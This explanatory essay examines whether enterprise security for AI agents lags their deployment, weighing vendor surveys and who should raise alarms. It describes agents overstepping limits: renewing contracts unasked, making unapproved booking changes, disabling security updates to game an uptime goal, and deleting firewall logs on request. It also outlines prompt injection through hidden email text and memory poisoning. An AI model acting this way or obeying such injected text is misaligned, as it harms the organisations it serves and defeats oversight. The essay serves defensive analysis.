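# Is the security of AI agents lagging behind their deployment, and who inside an organisation should raise the alarm?

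## What AI agents can do, what securing them involves and who does it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a task, using tools such as email, code or databases. Organisations use agents to handle paperwork, answer customers and write software, which requires access to internal data and systems. People disagree about whether security teams are keeping up. Some think security has fallen well behind, while others think organisations mostly hold back the agents they cannot yet secure. A third group doubts that catching up would be enough, since attackers can fool the underlying models. There is also a more practical disagreement about whose job it is to give the warning when somebody inside the organisation sees a risk.

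The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US government in March. Anthropic said the common thread is that agents decide what actions to take and then take them. It was responding to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. It asked only about systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded ordinary chatbots.

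A purchasing agent at an imaginary company shows the difference. It reads supplier emails, looks up contracts and pays invoices. When an invoice for €8,200 arrives, the scaffolding passes the email to the model with the company's instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to search the contract database, and the scaffolding runs the search and returns the result. The model finds that the price and quantity match the contract and outputs a payment request, and the scaffolding sends the order to the bank. A chatbot could have made the same comparison, but it would only have written "this invoice matches the contract", and a person would then have decided whether to pay.

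Ordinary accounting software already pays invoices without a person, but an AI agent can also adapt when an invoice doesn't fit fixed rules. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs from the developer of ChatGPT, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent do the same invoice work. The employee notices unusual details and decides whether to go ahead or ask. The software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, picks its tools, and adapts when information is missing. This flexibility is why organisations want agents, since supplier emails are messy and fixed rules fail on them, but it also means that an agent may carry on where a person would have asked and conventional software would have stopped.

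How much damage it can then do depends on its permissions, meaning what the organisation lets it read, change or send. The purchasing agent can read a mailbox and a contract database, change the payment records, and send emails and money. Organisations often grant more permissions than the task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote with five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that had access to everyone's meetings when it needed only those of the person asking. Even permission to read, which may look harmless next to permission to pay, can lead to damage. If the purchasing agent can read every contract and also email outsiders, it can send one supplier a competitor's prices, and no one can undo that.

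### Three ways the purchasing agent can cause harm

An attacker can mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent reads so that it follows them. For example, an email that looks like a routine invoice might include a line of white text under the signature, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and today's payments should go to a new account. The employee who set the agent to work never sees the line, and according to Anthropic, the agent has no reliable way to distinguish legitimate content from instructions hidden within it. Each additional tool gives the attacker another place to hide instructions, such as a web page, a PDF or search results. Many agents also keep notes for later use. If the purchasing agent saves the false bank details as a fact about the supplier, it may act on them weeks later, when the email is gone and a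 scan of incoming messages can no longer catch it.

Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, much as staff use passwords. An attacker who steals a purchasing agent's token can give orders to the payment system directly, without having to fool the model. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, attackers can exploit keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly.

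The agencies also describe a procurement agent very like this one. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Discovery is delayed because the activity looks like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs. The scenario is hypothetical, but it doesn't require an exotic attack, and most of the harm comes from the ordinary decisions to grant wide access and check it only once.

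Finally, the agent may exceed its task without an attacker being involved. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it, because invoices need signatures. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract, which would legally bind the company.

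Real cases exist, though some are small. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The directorate linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Its guidance gives the more worrying example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

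Security teams can easily miss this kind of harm, partly because their usual terms don't cover it. Anthropic points out that the standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events "without lawful authority" that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. If an agent does something unwanted with access it properly holds, that may not count as an incident. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information, all of which it was allowed to read. NIST had already listed the behaviour of uncompromised models among the risks it was asking about. But it described that behaviour as a threat to the same properties of information, and renewing a subscription doesn't obviously threaten any of them.

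The remedy depends on which of these has happened. A filter that catches suspicious text in emails won't stop a thief with a stolen token, and replacing the token won't stop an agent that renews contracts on its own initiative. A rule in the payment system requiring a person to approve any payment to a new account would help in more cases. It would stop the diverted payment and hinder the thief, but it wouldn't catch the renewal if the vendor's account were already on file, so the company also needs a check on new commitments. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and considers instructions to the model a weak defence by themselves.

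### What security requires, and how to measure a shortfall

Securing an agent requires knowing that it exists, limiting its permissions, monitoring what it does, and being able to stop it. None of these is unique to AI. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among NIST's respondents that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

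OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory that records each agent's accountable owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The security team can easily learn about agents bought through the usual channels, such as a finance department's purchasing agent, but staff also use unapproved agents without the team's knowledge or consent, a practice often called shadow AI. According to Microsoft, employees without technical training build many of the agents now in large companies, with tools that require little or no programming, and 29% of employees report using agents that their employer has not sanctioned. An inventory therefore goes out of date quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Refusing access is the stronger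 measure because it works even against agents nobody has found yet, at least on systems the organisation controls.

Under the long-established rule of least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For agents, the timing of permission checks needs to change. If a system checks the purchasing agent's rights only at start-up, an attacker can exploit access that was justified then but no longer is. The agencies want a check at each request and a person's approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of that advice would seem to rule out a purchasing agent that pays invoices by itself.

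Watching means keeping a record that connects the person who gave the task, the agent, the action and the result, and having a person or a tool review it. Both are hard, because agents can work faster than people can follow and, as the agencies note, their logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured. The record also has to be kept where the agent can't change or delete it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

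OpenAI treats halting an agent's work and withdrawing the authority behind it as separate operations. If a company only shuts down its purchasing agent, a token that the agent has already passed to another service may remain valid. Cancelling only the token may let work already under way continue, and neither operation recovers money that has left the account.

Security lag is the gap between the agents an organisation runs and those it has listed, limited and monitored, and can stop. An agent counts towards the lag if it fails any of these four conditions. For example, the purchasing agent counts if nobody knows how to switch it off, even if it is on the register with tight permissions and good logs.

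People looking at the same organisation can disagree about whether the lag is growing, because they can measure it in different ways. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and its security team has reviewed 40 of them and made sure they meet all four conditions. A year later it runs 300, and the team has reviewed 180. The share of agents reviewed has risen from 40% to 60%, but the number not reviewed has also risen, from 60 to 120.

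| | Start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 100 | 300 |
| Agents reviewed | 40 | 180 |
| Coverage (share reviewed) | 40% | 60% |
| Security lag (agents not reviewed) | 60 | 120 |

The security chief can truthfully tell the board that coverage has risen by half, from 40% to 60%, even though the number of unreviewed agents has doubled from 60 to 120. Security is catching up when measured by the share of agents reviewed, but falling behind when measured by the number left unreviewed. With *N* agents and coverage *c*, that number, the lag, is *N*(1 − *c*). When the number of agents triples, the unreviewed share therefore has to fall to a third of what it was to keep the lag the same. Here that would take coverage of 80%, or 240 agents out of 300. The team reviewed 140 more agents during the year, but the company added 200.

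The count matters more if each unreviewed agent gives an attacker a separate way in, while the share is a better guide to whether the team's methods are working. Both figures ignore differences between agents. If 10 of the original 100 agents could move money and none of those had been reviewed, while a year later 30 can and all of them have been, the company may well be safer despite the 120. OpenAI advises security chiefs to rank agents by what they could affect and how hard the effects would be to reverse.

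Unapproved agents belong in the total but nobody has counted them, so coverage calculated from the list of known agents is too high. Suppose there were no unapproved agents at the start of the year and 150 by the end. True coverage is then 180 out of 450, or 40%, the same as at the start, and the lag is 270 agents.

### Who does the securing

Most large organisations already divide up responsibility for risk. One widely used scheme is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association. The model distinguishes those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and those who audit both. The IIA's *Statements of Position* dates the latest update to 8 July 2026, and Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the update keeps the core structure.

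For the purchasing agent, the first line is the purchasing department. It includes the agent owner, the manager or team that wants the agent, pays for it and answers for its results. In the IIA's scheme, the people who run an activity also own its risks, even when the organisation has a security department. The second line provides expertise, monitoring and challenge. The IIA includes information and technology security in this work, so the security chief, usually titled chief information security officer or CISO, belongs here. Internal audit is the third line and answers to the board. It is the most familiar kind of independent reviewer, meaning a person or unit that checks the work of others and does not report to them.

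The divisions are looser in practice, because the lines are roles rather than departments and one team can hold two of them. A security team that also runs the company's login system both operates that system and oversees its risks. The IIA allows second-line leaders, such as the security chief, to report directly to the board, and some regulators require it. But the IIA holds that the second line is "never fully independent from management" whatever the reporting lines, because its advice and challenge are part of how management decides. Auditors keep their independence by not making management's decisions. An auditor who finds that the purchasing agent can pay anyone any amount reports it to management and the board, but cannot order the agent to be switched off.

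### Noticing, telling and deciding

Here, an alarm is a warning that reaches someone with the power to limit or stop an agent in time for them to act. Raising one involves three steps, which different people often carry out, and it can fail at any of them.

Someone first has to notice that something is wrong. An accounts clerk or monitoring software might spot that two payments to a familiar supplier went to an unfamiliar bank. Often, though, no one person has enough information to recognise the problem. The clerk may have seen the odd payments while the security team has seen a run of peculiar emails to the purchasing mailbox, and neither means much without the other. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) makes the general point that risks to the whole enterprise become harder to detect when information stays in separate departments.

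The clerk then has to tell someone, probably a team leader with no authority over the agent. So the warning needs escalation, which means passing it up to someone with more authority, perhaps several times. Even a well-founded warning is not yet an alarm if it goes no further than the team leader.

Someone must then decide whether to pause the purchasing agent. If it is paused, invoices go unpaid, suppliers complain, and staff have to do by hand the work they had stopped doing. The agent owner may look at the two payments, find that the supplier really has changed banks, and let the agent run. The alarm still worked, because the warning reached a person who could act on it, whether or not that person judged well. An organisation may also split the power, so that the security chief can cut off the agent's access within minutes but needs the agent owner's consent to halt purchasing. OpenAI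 advises organisations to write down, for every agent in live use, who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what has to happen before the agent resumes. Doing so settles much of the decision in advance, but the clerk still has to speak up, and somebody has to pass the message on.

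## The view that security has fallen behind

People who hold this view think organisations are taking on agents faster than anyone can list, limit or monitor them. Hillary Baron, a research executive at an industry body, says in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) that agents already work at scale, but "security and governance haven't kept pace with their autonomous actions". Christopher Steffen, who wrote a survey report for the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), thinks most organisations do have policies and trust them. He places the gap "between what's written down and what's enforced", as quoted in Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026).

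Part of the explanation is that employees can start an agent without asking the security team, but restricting it takes more work. Somebody has to work out what the agent needs before cutting its permissions, and removing the wrong one breaks it. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, says in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Meanwhile, in a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reports, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

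### What organisations report about their own agents

Nearly all the numbers behind this view come from surveys, many of which ask how well organisations list, limit, monitor and stop their agents.

Many security teams don't have a full list of their organisation's AI agents. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives by a company that sells login and access software, 47% were confident that they could identify every agent in their organisation, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed that they could. In EMA's survey, 47% had no reliable inventory of agents. The most alarming figure comes from The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

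The results depend heavily on how strictly the question is framed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 21% of organisations had a list that updates in real time, 32% had records that lag behind, and 40% had no list yet, though most of those planned to build one within a year. It would be accurate to say either that about a fifth of organisations keep a real-time list or that more than half keep some list.

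The gap between belief and practice is wider on permissions. Mascellino reports that 94% of EMA's respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least privilege. Only 34.2% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. The rest relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. EMA also found that organisations had shelved or ended 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of the leftover agents kept their credentials and their access to live systems. Because nobody uses these agents any more, an attacker's use of one would probably go unnoticed.

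Okta found that 21% of organisations govern agents' access through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions. If five agents share one login, the security team can't cut off one without cutting off the other four. In the survey that Zorz reports, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, about a quarter chose spelling out what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself were among the most common, although they fail when the agent doesn't follow instructions.

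In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 IT and security professionals, 53% said their organisation's agents had exceeded their intended permissions. EMA's figure was 65%.

More respondents say they can monitor AI systems in general than say they can trace everything an agent does. In Zorz's account, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Just over 46% of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days. The purchasing agent's owner would need that record to find out which suppliers it had paid wrongly. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, describes a similar gap in monitoring for errors, citing a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a monitoring company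 owned by Cisco. In that survey, 85% thought it important to see when AI makes things up, but only 58% said their organisation could monitor for it effectively.

Stopping an agent often takes hours. About a third of EMA's respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the full report on the survey of 445, 58% said that detection and response took five hours or longer. Okta's respondents were slightly more optimistic about withdrawing access. Of these, 26% said they could do it within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all.

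Perhaps the most direct evidence of a lag comes from a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals, which the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders ran in early 2026 for a report by the security vendor Check Point. According to TechInformed, 64% had agents in pilot or production, and 26% thought their security architecture was ready for AI workloads or needed only minor changes. Even if every organisation in the 26% had agents, at least 38% of the sample had agents on an architecture they didn't consider ready or nearly ready. The survey also supports Steffen's remark about paper and practice, since 45% had written AI security policies but only 14% actively enforced and audited them.

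Managers outside security are also worried. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In the survey, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. But 87% of respondents also wanted faster approval of AI projects, so they are not natural allies of the security department. The survey covered AI ranging from chatbots to predictive analytics, so only part of the result concerns agents.

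### The agencies' warning of May 2026

Government agencies don't sell agent security, so their opinion is a useful check on the vendors. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate. CISA said in its notice that organisations are increasingly building agents into mission-critical environments.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explains why even a diligent organisation might be behind, though it doesn't estimate how many are. The agencies say that security tools for agents have gaps and the relevant standards are immature. Rules that work for human staff do not always work for agents. Published lists of threats mostly describe weaknesses in language models or misuse of AI platforms, so they may leave out attacks that only work on agents. Test results can change with small changes in wording,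 and tests only partly reproduce live conditions, which in the agencies' judgement makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

If that is right, a security team could put the purchasing agent on its register, reduce its permissions, log its actions and rehearse switching it off, and still not know how well those controls would withstand an attack. Until methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest first checking whether the organisation could drop the tedious process instead of automating it.

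This supports the view that security is behind, but it is a judgement about the state of the art and doesn't show whether most organisations have followed the advice. Cyber security agencies also have their own reasons for caution, since the public is more likely to blame them for a breach than for a slow rollout of agents.

### Who paid, and what they asked

Most of the surveys have a company behind them that would gain if readers took the results to heart.

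| Survey | Company involved, and its business | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Zenity, agent security | 445 IT and security professionals |
| Cybersecurity Insiders, in TechInformed | Check Point, security products | 1,042 security and IT professionals |
| Okta, June | Okta, login and access software | 306 security executives |
| EMA, in Mascellino, September | Cequence, application and agent security | 202 IT and security leaders |
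| Splunk, in Palmer, October | Splunk, monitoring software | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff |
| October survey in Zorz | Illumio, security software (an executive comments) | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers |
| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec, November | Avanade, consulting (its chief executive comments) | 3,600 business decision-makers |

Zenity paid for the April survey and helped write the questions, as the Cloud Security Alliance disclosed. Okta's report ends by advising companies to give every agent its own managed identity, and names Okta's product for doing so. A sponsor can influence which questions are included and which answers reach the headline, though this doesn't make the answers false.

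One question in the April survey has produced two different figures, 53% and roughly 90%. The 53% were respondents who said their agents exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and only 8% said it never happened. In the announcement, Zenity's chief executive called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never", and "routine" is a strong word for something that happens occasionally.

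The word "incident" is used even more loosely. In the Check Point survey, 54% had confirmed at least one AI-related security incident, but these included staff using unapproved AI (41%), attackers using AI-generated content for phishing or deepfakes (37%) and sensitive data leaking to or through AI services (32%). A company that runs no agents could therefore be counted in the 54% because somebody sent its accounts department a deepfake. EMA's 65% is more relevant, but it combines the 29% of respondents who had seen a measurable effect on the organisation with the 36% who had caught the action before it did material harm, according to TechInformed's article on the survey. Someone who thinks security is keeping up could fairly cite those near misses as evidence that the controls worked.

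Respondents may not agree on what an agent is. In the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey, 43% said that more than half of their employees used agents regularly. In its February survey, only 40% had any agents in production. The two samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Many people in the April survey were probably counting chat assistants as agents.

The choice of answers can also bias a survey's result. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a questionnaire open to anyone with the link, asks how an organisation's use of agents has grown. Respondents with agents can describe the growth as stable, as moderate and planned, as quicker than they expected, or as "faster than we can track or govern". There is no option for rapid growth that went to plan, so a security chief who tripled the number of agents and reviewed every one would have to pick an inaccurate answer.

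### How a few answers can distort an estimate

The harshest criticism of security surveys predates AI agents. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research examined estimates of how much money people lose to online crime and concluded that readers should place no faith in them.

They mainly argue that a handful of answers can determine the total, because most people lose nothing to online crime and a few lose a great deal. If researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses in a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. That person may be lying, confused or just unlucky. Exaggerations also don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but claims have no upper limit. Researchers excluded two implausible answers from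 a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of about 5,000 people. Including them would have raised the estimate by $37.3 billion, making it about three times as large.

This argument would seriously undermine any survey that put a dollar figure on the damage from agents. It applies much less to the figures in this debate, which are mostly percentages of respondents who gave a certain answer. One liar among 445 respondents can shift a percentage by only about 0.2 points. The problem returns when analysts split a sample into small groups. Okta reports that security chiefs in Germany are the most confident about overseeing their agents but among the least advanced in governing them. That finding is based on about 26 people, or 8.5% of the sample.

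Another of Florêncio and Herley's arguments carries over better. People who have been through something may be keener to answer questions about it. If a share *p* of organisations has had an agent incident, and those organisations are *k* times as likely to respond as the others, then the survey will report

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

When incidents are rare, the reported rate is close to *k* times the true rate. When they are common, the distortion is smaller but still large enough to matter. Suppose 30% of organisations have had an incident and they are twice as likely to respond as the others (*k* = 2). The survey will then report 0.6 / 1.3, or 46%. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of organisations reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. Nobody knows what *k* was in that survey, and it could have been below one if embarrassed organisations kept quiet. But a fairly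 ordinary difference in willingness to respond could turn under a third into almost half. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would have the same imbalance.

Some surveys also deliberately exclude organisations without agents. Cequence describes EMA's respondents as working at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Economist Enterprise surveyed 804 business leaders with support from Rubrik, which sells controls for agents, and according to AAP all of them already had agents running. Such sampling is a sensible way to learn how well organisations control the agents they have, but it provides little information about "enterprises" in general and no count of those that decided to wait.

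Survey answers also vary with seniority. In a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, leaders and practitioners disagreed most about how well their organisation governs AI. Okta asked only executives, so its results might have been different if it had asked the people who handle the agents' credentials.

### Whether agreement between surveys helps

A defender of the surveys can reply that so many are unlikely to agree by chance, since different companies paid for them and different people answered them, including engineers and business managers. However researchers word the question, a large share of organisations lack a full list of their agents, firm limits on them or a complete record of what they do.

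Agreement between surveys rules out some explanations, such as a fluke in one sample or one badly worded question, but not a bias that all the surveys share. Florêncio and Herley give an example from surveys about sex. Men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. The same discrepancy turns up in the United States, Britain, France, New Zealand and Norway, which suggests that every survey has the same fault, probably a small number of men who exaggerate wildly.

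The surveys of agents are also less independent than they look. The Cloud Security Alliance ran at least three of them, and Cybersecurity Insiders ran both the Check Point survey and its own *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which had 1,253 respondents. Surveys with different sponsors may well therefore share the same methods. Opposite findings can also serve a sponsor's sales pitch equally well. 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* covers a survey by Apono, which sells access management. In that survey, 98% of security respondents said that concerns about security and data had delayed agent projects, added reviews or reduced their scope, which is nearly the opposite of organisations rushing ahead.

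The best check on this view is a survey with no vendor named as sponsor. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, two security practitioners, asked more than 300 security professionals how their organisations secure AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that respondents mostly used security tools they already had, and that products made specially for AI came last. Dedicated controls were least common for the parts that make agents work: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data passing through the agent, and the credentials it acts with. When asked what worried them most, respondents most often named the data and the credentials.

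This view places the weakness where the vendors do, but makes a more modest claim about its size. An agent without a dedicated control may still be protected, because an ordinary access system can restrict its credentials as it would an employee's. Zeltser thinks existing tools probably haven't caught up with agents, and cites the respondents' worries as a reason. The survey avoids bias from a sponsor's interest, but its respondents chose to take part, as they did in the other surveys, so self-selection can still bias the results.

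The contrasts within a single survey are harder to dismiss. The figures for general visibility and for auditing every action come from the same sample, so self-selection can't easily explain the 35-point gap between them. A vendor could still have made the second question very demanding, and "every action" is a demanding standard. There is also a bias in the other direction, because security staff have some reason to flatter their own work and can't report an agent they have never heard of. The surveys are good evidence that incomplete lists and loose permissions are common, but they are much too rough to settle whether the problem affects 40% of organisations or 70%.

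### Whether the gap is growing

Saying that security has fallen behind suggests that the gap is growing, which a single survey can't show. Comparing the Cloud Security Alliance's 53% from April with EMA's 65% from September doesn't establish a rise either, because the questions and samples were different. Although the first figure is dated April, the respondents answered in September and November 2025. All these percentages are shares of organisations, not agents, so the number of unreviewed agents could grow even if the percentages stayed the same.

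In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the plainest claim of a trend, writing that the gap between the adoption of AI and readiness to secure it "continues to widen". They drew on more than 20 experts, 14 of whom scored possible priorities in a workshop, and permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. Because the experts were ranking what to work on, their ranking can't show whether the gap grew. Several contributors work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, which they disclose in detail. Others work at RAND, a research institute, which had independent reviewers look for signs of influence.

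Gekker and colleagues cite the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey as evidence that the gap is widening. In that survey, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, and 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. But expecting AI to matter is not the same as deploying it, and the 29-point difference would show widening only if it were larger than in an earlier year. The Forum repeats the survey annually, so its next edition offers a better test of the claim.

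## The view that deployment is held to what can be secured

The next edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), came out in January 2026 and reports that the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so only once. About a third of organisations still have no process. Gekker and colleagues' figure was therefore already out of date when they cited it in July as a sign of a widening gap, and the newer figure suggests that the gap had narrowed.

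The Forum's count is weaker evidence about agents, because it covers organisations with a checking process, not agents that have been checked. Even if the share of unchecked agents also fell from 63% to 36%, the number of unchecked agents would still have grown if the total number of agents rose by more than 75%.

On this view, organisations mostly hold back the agents they can't yet secure, so weak controls tend to go with limited deployment. For example, a company that can't reliably check where its purchasing agent sends money might let the agent match invoices to contracts and draft the payments, but have a clerk send them. A survey would record this company as having poor controls, even though its agent can't pay anyone. Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, quotes Rom Carmel, chief executive of Apono, who rejects talk of agents rapidly taking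 over company work and says that security chiefs "are pressing the brakes".

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument, that safety already sets strong "speed limits" on AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because nobody can test a complex model for every situation it will meet. But in one of their own examples, a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, did well in internal tests and was already in use in hospitals when it was found to miss two thirds of cases there.

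### How teams restrict their agents

The best evidence for this view comes from people who build agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, and focused on the 86 survey responses about agents in live use or pilots. Of these agents, 68% carry out at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% carry out fewer than five. Employees make up 52% of the main users, outside customers 40%, and other software the rest. Interviewees said they started with employees because mistakes matter less inside the organisation and colleagues can catch them.

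In 16 of the 20 cases, the interviewed teams also set the agent's workflow in advance. One agent used in insurance, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in a sandbox, where it can't affect live systems.

When Pan and colleagues asked about security, the teams mostly described limits on what the agent can do. Six teams give it read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems, writes a report and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three teams use sandboxes, including one whose agent rewrites old code in a copy of the real system and merges it only after software checks pass. Another team built a layer between the agent and the company's tools that hides most of what the tools can do. Another gives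 the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but admitted that agents can get around this when documents and tools have conflicting permissions.

In five of the 20 cases, fitting the agent into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the team could use it. That is almost exactly what this view predicts. But five cases is not many, and the other restrictions may have a different explanation.

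### Whether security is the reason

Pan and colleagues' interviewees said they put quality and correctness before security. They limit how many steps an agent takes because problems are complex, the agent's planning is unpredictable and long runs take time. Security is largely a by-product, since an agent that can only read is safer whatever the reason for the restriction. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, while 17% chose compliance and user trust.

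This is a serious problem for the view, because restrictions meant to compensate for unreliable models will probably loosen as models become more reliable. A company might let its purchasing agent only draft payments, and have a clerk approve them, because the agent sometimes misreads invoices. Once the agent stops misreading them, the company loses its reason for keeping the clerk, but an attacker can still hide instructions in a supplier's email.

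A limit of 10 steps is also a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. The purchasing agent needs only two tool calls to pay a false invoice, one to search the contracts and one to send the money. A more useful measure, suggested by OpenAI, is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. By that measure, an agent that drafts a hundred payments for a clerk to approve is more restricted than one that makes a single payment without approval. Reading can be harmful too, and 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieve confidential or sensitive data.

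Pan and colleagues also did not use a random sample. They found their first interviewees through their professional network and advertised the survey at Berkeley events, on social media and through similar contacts. Participants could skip questions, so the 68% comes from 60 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

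I'd worry more about the agents such a study can't reach.

 

It covers systems that engineering teams built and were willing to discuss, so it misses unapproved agents. Senior leaders' caution does little to limit those agents.

The data are also old for this field, since Pan and colleagues finished collecting them in November 2025. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June, has the fullest newer figures. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Large companies clearly got past whatever was holding them back, but the survey doesn't show whether they secured their agents first or accepted more risk.

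### Evidence that security worries delay projects

In several surveys, respondents describe security as an obstacle to deploying agents. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, which covers about 500 organisations, nearly two thirds of respondents named security and risk as the main barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulation or technical limits. Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers found that 69% thought security concerns were slowing adoption. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of businesses in a survey by the accounting firm KPMG had barred agents from acting autonomously in certain high-risk uses, and nearly 60% planned to have employees validate every output.

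Security teams also seem cautious about their own use of AI. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports research by the security company Flashpoint in which only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, and many worried about the negative effects of agents. The World Economic Forum reports that 77% of organisations use AI for cybersecurity, most often to detect phishing, but the two surveys probably counted different things.

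It is less clear how much these worries delay agent projects. Mitchell reports that 77% of respondents to the Apono survey described moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny, and only 21% described significant delays or a reduced scope. A single additional review meeting would be enough to put a company in the 77%. About one in ten of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues said that operating costs, too, had constrained their organisation's use of agents.

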